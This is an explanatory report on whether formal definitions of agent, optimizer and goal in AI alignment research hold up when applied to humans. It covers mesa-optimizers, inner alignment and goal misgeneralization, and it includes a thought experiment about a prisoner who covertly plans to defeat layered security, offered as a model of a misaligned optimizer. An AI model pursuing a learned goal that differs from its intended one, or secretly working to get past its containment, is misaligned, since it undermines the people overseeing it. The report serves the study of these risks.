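# Using humans as a test case for formal definitions of agency and goals

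## What the human check is, and the concepts it needs

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Its researchers want to know whether a trained system is an agent, has goals of its own, intends the effects of its actions, and deceives the people who oversee it. To answer precisely, they need definitions of "agent", "goal", "intend" and "deceive" that apply to things as different as a neural network and a thermostat, and several groups have proposed formal ones in terms of algorithms, probability or causation. One simple test of such a definition, called the human check in this report, is to apply it to people. People are the usual example of things that have goals, form intentions and deceive, so if a definition implies that they do none of this, something has probably gone wrong.

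A dispute from 2019 shows the check in use. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The paper focused on mesa-optimizers, which are optimizers produced by another optimizer, such as a training process, and it used humans as an example. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced human brains that pursue other things, so a couple who decide not to have children may do well by their own objective and badly by evolution's. Later that year, Matthew Barnett replied in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, are "clearly not mesa optimizers" by this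 definition, since most of the optimizing that people do is implicit.

The disagreement matters in practice because a definition guides what researchers look for inside a system. If a dangerous network must contain an explicit objective, researchers can sensibly plan to find the objective and read it. Barnett pointed out that this becomes much harder if the network has no clean objective. Definitions also determine which systems count as risky. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues want an account of agency partly so that evaluators can tell whether a model is dangerously agentic, and so that designers can build systems that are not. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objectives may still be helpful because being helpful serves them, so good behaviour is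 no substitute for such an account.

### The argument and the replies to it

Barnett's objection has a form that works against any definition of this kind:

1. The definition implies that people lack the property.
2. People have the property.
3. So the definition is wrong.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Some of Barnett's readers rejected the first, replying that people do search for plans and so satisfy the definition. Whether they do depends on what happens in brains, which the next section discusses. If we assume for now that the first premise is true, three responses remain.

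Someone in the discussion under Barnett's post suggested changing the definition of an optimizer to drop the requirement of internal search. Something would then count as an optimizer when it makes sense to interpret its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. The original safety worry still applies under this definition, because a trained system may pursue something other than what its training selected for, whatever its internal mechanism.

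One can instead give up the second premise and accept that people are not optimizers. Barnett leans toward this view, and calls the picture of people as optimizers "a low resolution model" that more detailed accounts of decision-making should replace. Barnett also points out a drawback. People can be very dangerous, so if they are not optimizers, a system can be dangerous without being an optimizer, and the concept of an optimizer becomes somewhat less useful as a warning sign.

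Another response is that the definition names a different property from the one people obviously have. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, took this view in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. A computer running a linear program solver is an optimizer in that it solves a computational optimization problem, whereas a human is an optimizer in that they act on their environment to push it reliably in some direction. If the word covers both properties, both sides of the dispute can be right, but somebody still has to show which property makes a system risky.

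Work on formal definitions of agency mostly takes the second premise, that humans are agents, for granted and runs the check on its own definitions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) remarks that humans "might be the most prototypical example of an agent" and reports that its method classifies humans as agents, because people usually change their behaviour when they learn that its consequences have changed. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018), a doctoral thesis that looks for agents inside very simple mathematical universes, states the premise more strongly: "it cannot be denied, for example, that humans are agents". Biehl also counts bacteria as agents, but acknowledges that others disagree and invites sceptical readers to substitute "humans" wherever the thesis mentions living organisms.

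Biehl also gives a more careful form of the check, the "non-preclusion argument": if some known agents exhibit a phenomenon, a definition of agency must not make it impossible. The definition need not require every agent to exhibit the phenomenon, since a definition that required everything any agent has ever done would fit few agents, possibly none. Biehl applies the argument to the common practice of representing an agent by a fixed set of variables in a model. A woman who stayed at home this morning could have gone to work, and would then have occupied other regions of space, and hence other variables. (Biehl's own example uses fish in two identical aquariums.) A fixed set cannot capture this, so Biehl rejects it as a general definition. Biehl concedes that nobody can observe what would have happened, so the premise rests on what the laws of physics make plausible. That makes it less certain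 than the claim that humans are agents, though still hard to doubt.

The example also suggests that "humans" is too broad a category to test. Kenton and colleagues observe that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. It is better to apply a definition to a human episode, meaning a specific stretch of someone's behaviour. The verdict may well differ between a man working out how to clear his debts and the same man strolling to the shop. When a definition implies that a property is absent from an episode, this can count against the definition only if the property is plainly present. A later section discusses whether people are a good standard at all.

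### False exclusion and false inclusion

A definition makes a false exclusion when it denies a property to something that clearly has it, such as a person. It makes a false inclusion when it attributes the property to something that clearly lacks it. The usual example is a rock. Kenton and colleagues imagine one that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No agent could do more to reduce the flow of water, yet the rock does it by accident, and a definition that required only that a thing's behaviour be optimal for some outcome would include it. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything; its designer did the optimizing. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add a "cheese-craving stone". Because it cannot move, it does as well as it can at reaching the cheese,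 and a careless measure would not distinguish its behaviour from the best possible pursuit of cheese. People have made this error outside philosophy too. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, mention the gods once held responsible for thunder and wind.

Passing the human check alone proves little in a definition's favour, because a definition that calls everything an agent would pass. The definition also needs to be tested on something like a rock, which it should exclude. Testing only on rocks would have the same problem, since a definition that calls nothing an agent would pass. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* has a working list of about twenty varied cases on which to try out terms such as "agent" and "optimizer", with humans first and a bottle cap, a thermostat and a plant further down.

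A definition of agency that is too narrow harms safety work because researchers may overlook a dangerous system that lacks a feature the definition requires. One that is too broad also does harm, since it covers so much that it no longer picks out anything to worry about. *Active Inference* (2026) finds that the notion of agency AI research inherited from Wooldridge and Jennings is too broad. They offered a weak definition and a strong one at the turn of the century, and the weak one, which stresses autonomy and goal-directedness, survived. The paper argues that these two properties are not enough for everything people want to use the concept for. It also warns against fixing this by making agency so human that AI systems could hardly have it. That warning matters for the human check, which requires a definition to include people but not to exclude everything else.

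### Behavioural and structural definitions

A behavioural definition depends only on what a system does, or would do, in given circumstances. A structural definition requires something particular inside the system. If two people are asked for twelve times twelve, both may reply 144, one by working it out and the other by remembering the answer from school. If they answered every such question alike, no behavioural definition of "calculating" could distinguish them, but a structural one could.

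In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer structurally, by the algorithm a system physically implements, so input-output behaviour does not settle whether a system is one. They did this to exclude the bottle cap. Rajcic and Søgaard find the same division between structure and behaviour in research on goal-directedness, where some investigators estimate goals from observed behaviour and others probe a model's internal states for them.

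Structural definitions tend to risk false exclusion, because a person may achieve the expected result through different machinery from what the definition requires, and nobody can yet inspect a brain well enough to check. Behavioural definitions tend to risk false inclusion, because a rock lodged in a pipe can block it as well as a person could. A behavioural definition can exclude the rock without looking inside it by considering what the rock would do in other circumstances. If the pipe were too wide for the rock to block, the rock would still just sit there, while a plumber would fetch a bigger one. Kenton and colleagues build their definition on this idea.

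### Policies, utility functions and causal models

Most of the definitions in later sections use a few formal notions, which an example from MacDermott and colleagues can illustrate. Mr Jones has a lawn with a sprinkler that he can turn on or leave off.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation. If Mr Jones waters when the soil is dry but forgets one time in five, his policy is π(water | dry) = 0.8, meaning he waters with probability 0.8 when the soil is dry. The policy also covers situations that may never arise, so watching Mr Jones for a week shows only part of it.

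A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Suppose a green lawn adds 10 to Mr Jones's utility, and the water and trouble subtract 2. Suppose also that the grass turns green with probability 0.9 if he waters and 0.3 if he does not. His expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 for watering and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for leaving the sprinkler off. If he maximises expected utility, he waters.

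A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. It can be used to work out what would happen if one of them changed. A small model of the garden has variables for rain, soil, sprinkler and grass. The grass depends on the rain and the sprinkler, and the sprinkler depends on the soil through Mr Jones. Kenton and colleagues write the equation for each variable V as V = f(other variables, ε), where ε stands for influences the model leaves out.

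An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. Formally, do(sprinkler = on) replaces the sprinkler's own equation with "sprinkler = on" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The textbook *Foundations of computational agents* specifies that the variable must be set by some means other than manipulating other variables in the model. An intervention therefore differs from an observation. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the soil was probably dry, because that is when Mr Jones waters, but this inference fails if a neighbour's child turned it on for fun. Interventions also give causation its direction. As *Causality: a brief introduction* explains, turning on the sprinkler today would change how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today, provided that nobody anticipated it.

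One can also intervene on a rule instead of a value. For example, one could replace the lawn with a hardier grass that turns green with probability 0.9 whether or not anyone waters it. Watering would still yield 7, but leaving the sprinkler off would now yield 9, so Mr Jones would have reason to stop once he found out. MacDermott and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as the most important mark of an agent, since it shows that he watered because of the effect watering had.

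### The intentional stance

Several later definitions draw on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

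In Dennett's everyday example, Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics, who did not see the Gardners as having beliefs and desires, could reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, which would have to include details such as how the car brakes at a crossroads to avoid a collision.

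Dennett defines a believer in the fullest sense as any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. People easily meet this definition, since the strategy works on them "almost all the time". The risk is that the definition also includes things that aren't believers. Dennett gives the example of treating a lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up its beliefs and desires to fit.

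One objection to this answer is that the usefulness of the stance seems to depend on what the observer already knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat without it, and the Martians could predict us without it, so perhaps people are believers only in the eyes of the less well informed. Dennett replies that the choice of stance is free but its success is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian computes every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares, but does not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett says the Martian has missed a real pattern. This seems right about stockbrokers, but it draws no sharp line between the simplest believers and systems with no beliefs. Dennett does not want such a line. He grants the thermostat a few beliefs with so little content that the same device could regulate the water in a tank. A system needs a complicated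 interior to be predictable in as many ways as a person is, so this behavioural definition also constrains structure. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies the graded view to AI safety and recommends that researchers ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents".

People satisfy Dennett's definition almost by construction, but the intentional stance still gives no stable answer about what they believe and want when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett concludes that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has.

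## Optimizers defined by internal search for an explicit objective

### The parts of the definition

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches a set X of candidates for an x that makes O(x) high, where O is an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. An objective that an observer merely reads into the system's behaviour does not count.

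A phone's route planner satisfies all four. Its candidates are routes, it compares many of them, it scores each by travel time, and a programmer could point to the code that adds up the minutes. A commuter who turns left at the bakery because that is the way to work may take the same route without doing any of this. An image classifier also fails the definition because, although training has made its errors rare, the classifier itself generally doesn't search.

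The definition does not specify how many candidates a system must consider, how much of its behaviour must come from search, or what makes a representation explicit. Most of the dispute about humans is over these points. Hubinger and colleagues remark that nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which made it hard to judge whether a given network was one.

In machine learning, a training algorithm searches for settings of a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, that score well on an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the *base optimizer* and its objective the *base objective*. If the resulting network is a mesa-optimizer, the objective it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training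 an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things would score just as well as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. They call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective *inner alignment*.

### Why humans were the standard example

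In the analogy with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and genetic fitness is roughly its objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as only carrying out heuristics that evolution has tuned. Humans also run goal-directed optimization in their brains, which lets them do things without precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. *Mesa optimization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, classifies humans as mesa-optimizers because they are optimizers produced by natural selection, which is itself an optimization process.

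A footnote in the 2019 paper cautions that the analogy with evolution would not stand up to intense scrutiny, and describes evolution as an evocative comparison and also, to some extent, an existence proof. The existence proof requires that people search for an explicit objective. If they do not, evolution still illustrates how a product of selection can pursue something other than what selection favoured, but it does not show that selection can produce a system that does search for one.

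The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect searchers. Suppose a base optimizer has P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the number of candidates still in play. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Producing a learner that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer spreads the remainder over the N situations, whereas the learner can apply all x bits to whichever situation it faces. The total applied to each situation is therefore

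(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the x that makes this largest. Take P = 1000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With 10 situations the best x is 5, and the learner supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits applied to each. With 40 situations the best x is 20, and it supplies 20 of 35. More varied surroundings thus favour creatures that work things out for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It gives a reason why evolution might have produced brains that search, but only evidence about brains can show whether it did.

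### Barnett's objection and the replies

The discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* clarified the two parts of Barnett's claim that most human optimization is implicit. Barnett suspects that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives for each action, so most of the optimization comes from the heuristics that determine which alternatives come up. Barnett also sees little reason to think that the final choice compares those alternatives against an explicit objective. Both parts are guesses for which Barnett cites no studies.

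Wei Dai replied that the 9/11 attackers must surely have searched through possible plans for ones that served their objective. Barnett granted that a person who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet, writes down their costs and picks the one with the lowest cost would count as an optimizer, and that terrorist organisations may deliberate in this way. His objection concerned more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and working at a job. This is a large concession, because the definition then fits much of the human behaviour that would most worry someone concerned with safety.

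Dai also asked for a realistic example of a system that generalises dangerously without any search. Barnett had none ready, but later described a simulated lunar lander. Every landing pad in its training was red, so it learned fixed rules for steering towards red ground and would steer just as competently into a red crater.

Another commenter observed that some human optimization is explicit, "like if someone is trying to get out of debt", and asked whether it matters for safety that a system also does other things. When Barnett replied that very little human optimization is explicit, the commenter offered a thought experiment about three prisoners. Alice is obsessed with escaping, and she eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as this helps her escape. Carol reads, socialises and works, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He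 spends half an hour, in scattered moments, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half hour before sleep thinking hard about how to escape.

Bob's day is 96% like Carol's, but from the prison architect's point of view he is much more like Alice. Suppose the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five fail together by chance, a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Bob and Alice can arrange for all five to fail at once. Alice will probably find a way sooner, but the commenter regards this as a difference of degree. The important question is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour.

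This seems right, and it settles one question the definition left open. A system that searches for an hour a day should count as an optimizer, or at least as one during that hour. Barnett's other doubt remains, because the example only assumes that Bob thinks hard about escaping. Whether such thinking compares plans against an explicitly represented objective depends on how brains work.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the risk did not depend on the answer. In Shah's formulation, the danger is that a system's capabilities might generalise while its objective does not, where the intentional stance determines what the objective is. Shah agreed that the definition matters for choosing solutions, and doubted that tools for finding a mesa-objective in a network's weights would work on a system like Bob, who is still risky. Shah distinguished three levels of worry:

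| Level | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Most general | The system generalises in some harmful way |
| Middle | It makes sense to call the system goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective |
| Most specific | The system contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function |

Readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about the most specific level, and Shah wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle level.

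Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, largely agreed. In comments collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik separated two claims that the paper had combined. Mikulik was happy to drop the first, that optimization is a good description of agents. The second, which Mikulik labelled "Mesa≠Base", is that a system's own goals are in general distinct from the reward that selected it. Humans are consistent with the second claim, since their goals differ from genetic fitness regardless of how their brains work.

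Barnett thought the intentional-stance redefinition mentioned earlier would give the same result. Mikulik replied that this was easy to do, but that a useful term for the distinction would take no view on what goals are. Mikulik also thought there was more to goals than the stance covers, because neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain and people experience their own goals directly. Mikulik also answered a possible objection, that talk of "the system's goals" assumes too much without a good theory of goal-directedness. Mikulik argued that any theory that allows for goals will allow a system's goal to differ from the criterion that selected the system.

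Mesa≠Base passes the human check easily because it requires so little. But it gives no guidance on where to look inside a system, and Mikulik expected solutions to inner alignment to come from a definite view of how agents are built. Later work has nevertheless moved toward definitions with fewer structural requirements. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines its subject without the structural assumptions of the 2019 paper, and *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" does not require explicit search. Hubinger has kept that requirement. In another exchange with Mikulik, Hubinger said that humans probably do meet it but are "fairly non-central", and that a bag of heuristics probably would not unless the heuristics guided a planning process.

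### The chest-and-keys agent

Barnett's second objection concerned an artificial agent in the chest-and-keys environment, which moves through a maze and earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. If keys are scarce during training, going to the nearest key is nearly always worthwhile. An agent that learned to do this would keep collecting keys in a maze where keys were plentiful and chests rare, long after it had enough.

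Barnett argued that a simple network could produce the same behaviour with two rules: if a key is in sight, move towards it, and otherwise follow the wall. An observer would naturally suppose that the agent instead ranks its possible moves by how many keys they will bring. The only selection in Barnett's imagined network is a final step that takes the action with the largest output, so the network is not an optimizer by the 2019 definition, even though its failure is exactly the kind that the paper warned about. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later trained agents in such an environment and found that they collected more keys than they could use, but this behaviour alone does not show whether the agents searched.

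Mikulik considered agents trained by Q-learning, which teaches a network to estimate the future reward from each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Mikulik called this rudimentary optimization because the agent compares actions using numbers that arguably represent its objective. Other training methods adjust the agent's policy directly and give it no such estimates. Two agents could therefore take the same paths to the same keys, but only the one trained by Q-learning would have a claim to be an optimizer. Mikulik doubted that collecting keys would show mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple, and thought philosophers could reasonably disagree.

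### What experiments find about human search

Barnett's guesses about people are partly testable. The best-known experiment distinguishes planning from repeating choices that were rewarded. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people each play a two-step game for money 201 times. In the first step, they chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to one screen, X, 70% of the time and another, Y, the other 30%. B did the reverse. On either screen, they then chose between two more symbols, each of which paid out with a probability that changed slowly over the session.

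Trials in which a player chooses A, lands on Y (the less likely result) and wins can distinguish planning from repetition. A player who repeats whatever won will choose A again, while a player who plans will see that Y looks good and that B usually leads there. If the best symbol on Y now seems to win 60% of the time and the best on X 40%, A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and B is worth 0.54, so the planner switches to B.

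People combined planning with repeating choices that had led to a win. They were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, but the effect depended on whether the win had come by the usual route, as it would for a planner. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, with a weight from 0 (no planning) to 1 (only planning). The median weight was 0.39.

Later work suggests that number may be too high or too low. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that some strategies without forward planning can produce choices that look planned. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) found that people given clearer instructions relied almost entirely on planning, which suggests that some earlier players had misunderstood the game. *The Curse of Planning* (Otto,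 Gershman and colleagues, 2013) found that players went back to repeating choices that had been rewarded when a second task occupied their memory. So there is probably no single figure for how much humans plan.

The two-step game also requires very little search, since it offers only two first moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that people look several moves ahead in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. A model that builds a tree of possible moves, scores the positions and discards poor branches predicted people's choices well, and it fitted stronger players best when it searched deeper. This is good evidence for something like search, although a model can predict choices without copying the process that produces them.

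Brain scans provide more direct evidence. In *Model-based choices involve prospective neural activity* (2015), Doll, Duncan and colleagues built a similar game in which different paths contained different categories of object. Each category produces a recognisable pattern of brain activity, so the researchers could look for signs of a path before a player took it. They found these signs at the moment of choice, and the signs were associated with choices that reflected planning. People therefore seem, at least sometimes, to represent where an action leads before they choose it.

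Barnett was roughly right about the number of options. In *Take the first*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed handball players videos of attacks, froze the picture and asked what the player with the ball could do. The players came up with between two and three options on average. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 people, in which the actions that came to mind tended to be ones that had worked well in the past, even when that past success was irrelevant to the present problem. People then evaluated those actions by how well they suited the present problem. Heuristics therefore do much of the selecting, as Barnett supposed, but people still compare the options that remain. The 2019 definition sets no minimum number of candidates, so considering only a few does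 not disqualify anyone.

The remaining part of the definition is the objective function. In humans, this might be a common scale that the brain uses to compare different goods, such as a snack and a cinema ticket. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods in Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains while they chose among foods, trinkets and gambles for money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, rose with how much a person valued an item, regardless of its type. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in this region and in the ventral striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, consistently tracked value.

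Hayden and Niv (2021) reject this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They argue that the brain could choose without computing values, and that other quantities that vary with value could explain the signals. Even if the common scale is real, it supplies only part of what the definition requires. A signal that rises with how much someone wants a snack is a score, and the objective function is the rule that assigns the scores. Nobody has located that rule, and the discussion of utility functions below covers what it might contain.

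Barnett's first premise, that people fail the definition, is therefore too strong as a claim about people in general. The man working out how to clear his debts very probably searches. He may do little or no real search while strolling to the shop, but it is also less obvious that he is optimizing anything then, so it is not clear that the definition wrongly excludes him.

### Search and planning inside neural networks

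When the 2019 paper appeared, mesa-optimizers in trained networks were largely hypothetical. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, have since found planning in some of them. The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). It had learned from reward alone, without a built-in planning algorithm.

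The network stores its plan in "path channels". Each is a grid over the board associated mostly with one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The network starts short paths at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them from both ends. When a path runs into a wall, a negative value travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can form. When paths conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

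To check that the network relies on these plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moments. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. In 86.3% of cases, rewriting the channels that record box movements made the network take a different move that the researchers had chosen. The network has candidate plans and an internal process that builds, discards and selects among them, so it comes much closer to the 2019 definition than the chest-and-keys agent does.

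Evidence about language models is more mixed, and much of it comes from rhyme. To end a line of verse on a rhyme, a writer has to plan for the final word in advance. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this planning into forward planning, in which a model forms a representation of the word to come, and backward planning, in which that representation affects the words before it. A model that writes "an" because its answer will begin with a vowel would be planning backward. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the internal features that represent a rhyme and checked whether the earlier words in the line changed. They changed more than random variation between outputs would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

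However, a representation of a future word need not have any effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced that activity to see whether the rhyme changed. The replacement mattered only in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the other models, which continued to depend on the word they had to rhyme with. This does not necessarily contradict the other two papers, since a model could prepare a rhyme another way, but it shows why finding a plan inside a network is weaker evidence than showing that the network uses it.

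Planning a rhyme also falls short of search as the definition describes it. A model might settle on "rabbit" early and write towards it without considering any other word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a comparison. It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". That is about as many candidates as the handball players had, but what scores the two words is unknown.

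### What "explicit" requires

There is fairly good evidence that both the Sokoban network and the man with debts perform search, but their objectives are in doubt. Whether either counts as an optimizer depends on what "explicit" means, which the 2019 paper does not define. Dai raised this with Barnett, asking whether an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network would qualify or only a symbolic formula would. Barnett answered that an objective is explicit if someone could easily extract its content, and predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

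If an objective counts as explicit when it is encoded in the connections, both cases qualify. But "explicit" then adds almost nothing to the definition, because any system that selects among candidates must have something in its connections that favours some over others. In the Sokoban network, for example, the weights that continue a path in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, and Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this as a preference for turning only when the way ahead is blocked. This preference affects which plans the network forms, but it isn't listed as a goal anywhere in the network.

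Barnett's reading has a different problem because ease of extraction depends on the investigator. Earlier researchers needed trained statistical probes to read the Sokoban network's plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues could read them directly from the channels. If somebody does the same for its objective, the network will become an optimizer on Barnett's reading without having changed, even though the definition was supposed to depend only on a system's internal structure. The same difficulty arises in another form with humans. The man with debts can say that he wants to owe nothing by June, so in one sense his objective is easy to extract, but what people report about their reasons does not always match what moves them.

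Mikulik offers a reading between these two, contrasting a system that merely looks as if it optimises for X with one that "internally uses an evaluation of X to make decisions". On this reading, the evaluation must exist and the choices must depend on it, but it need not be easy to interpret. Researchers could test for this by altering the evaluation and checking whether the choices change accordingly. The reported interventions on the Sokoban network changed its plans but did not change what makes one plan better than another. In people, brain scans have found signals that rise and fall with value, but scientists still disagree about whether those signals are evaluations.

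## Optimizers defined by the outcomes they bring about

Two definitions in alignment research identify optimizers by their results alone, so applying them to people does not require finding an evaluation inside the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 definition measures how unlikely it was that a result so good would come about by chance. Alex Flint's 2020 definition depends on whether a system still reaches the same result when something disturbs it. People easily meet both definitions, but so do some things that nobody would call optimizers. Both definitions can also attribute to a person a goal that the person does not have.

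### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of how large any set of them is. In simple cases one just counts. To score an outcome, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, divide by the total and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

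*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits.

Suppose a thief opens a bicycle lock with four dials. The dials have 10,000 settings and only one opens the lock, so the thief has hit one outcome in 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The figure changes with the ranking and with the baseline, meaning the outcomes that one treats as possible and how likely one takes each to be:

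| Whose ranking | Baseline | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's | All settings of the dials | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 |
| The owner's, who wants the lock shut | All settings of the dials | All of them | 0 |
| The thief's | "Open" and "shut", equally likely | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| The thief's | The owner moved only the last dial | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| The thief's | Nobody touches the lock | 1 in a billion, say | 29.9 |

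The thief does the same thing in every row. The baseline in the last row is what would happen if the agent did not act, as in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*.

The thief scores 13.3 bits whether he watched the owner dial the code, tried every setting in turn or guessed right first time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the number of attempts should count. Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate and more complicated matter, because it depends on who is searching. People give themselves little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would struggle to find. Ordinary human behaviour easily passes this test, since getting home from work scores very highly against a baseline of random movement.

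Luck is a more serious problem. Any particular series of 30 coin tosses has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so one could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that series and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that assuming a mind is at work shortens the total description of what happens, and that no simpler description does as well. The imagined mind fails this test because describing what it wanted takes as long as listing the tosses. A coin that always lands heads fails too, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description that does as well. A thief who steals from the same street for a month passes, because an observer who knows that the thief wants bicycles can predict which locks will be open by morning, even if the observer can't predict how the thief will turn the dials.

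### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, explains why it is so hard to choose a baseline when the optimizer is a person. A *selection* process can try many candidates, find out how good each one is and keep the best. For example, an algorithm can test thousands of settings for a neural network, and an observer can compare its final choice with a random one. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course during a single flight, so an observer can compare that flight only with flights that never happened, and has to decide which of those to include.

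Most human action is control. A family that builds a house on its plot cannot build several others there and keep the best. People can do some selection beforehand. *Control vs Selection* gives the example of considering a few blueprints and building only one. Demski notes that the best known way to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do.

The definition of an optimizer by internal search covers only selection. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhat before they reach selection, and lists examples in rough order: a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program. The man walking to the shop was a doubtful case under the search definition, but he qualifies as a controller because he steps round puddles, waits for a gap in the traffic and arrives.

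### The bottle cap and the Go player

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan objected to definitions, including Yudkowsky's, that say a system optimizes for something to the extent that the world contains much more of it than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Under these definitions, a cap on a bottle of water would count as an optimizer, since the water would probably spill or evaporate without it. Filan credits Demski with the example.

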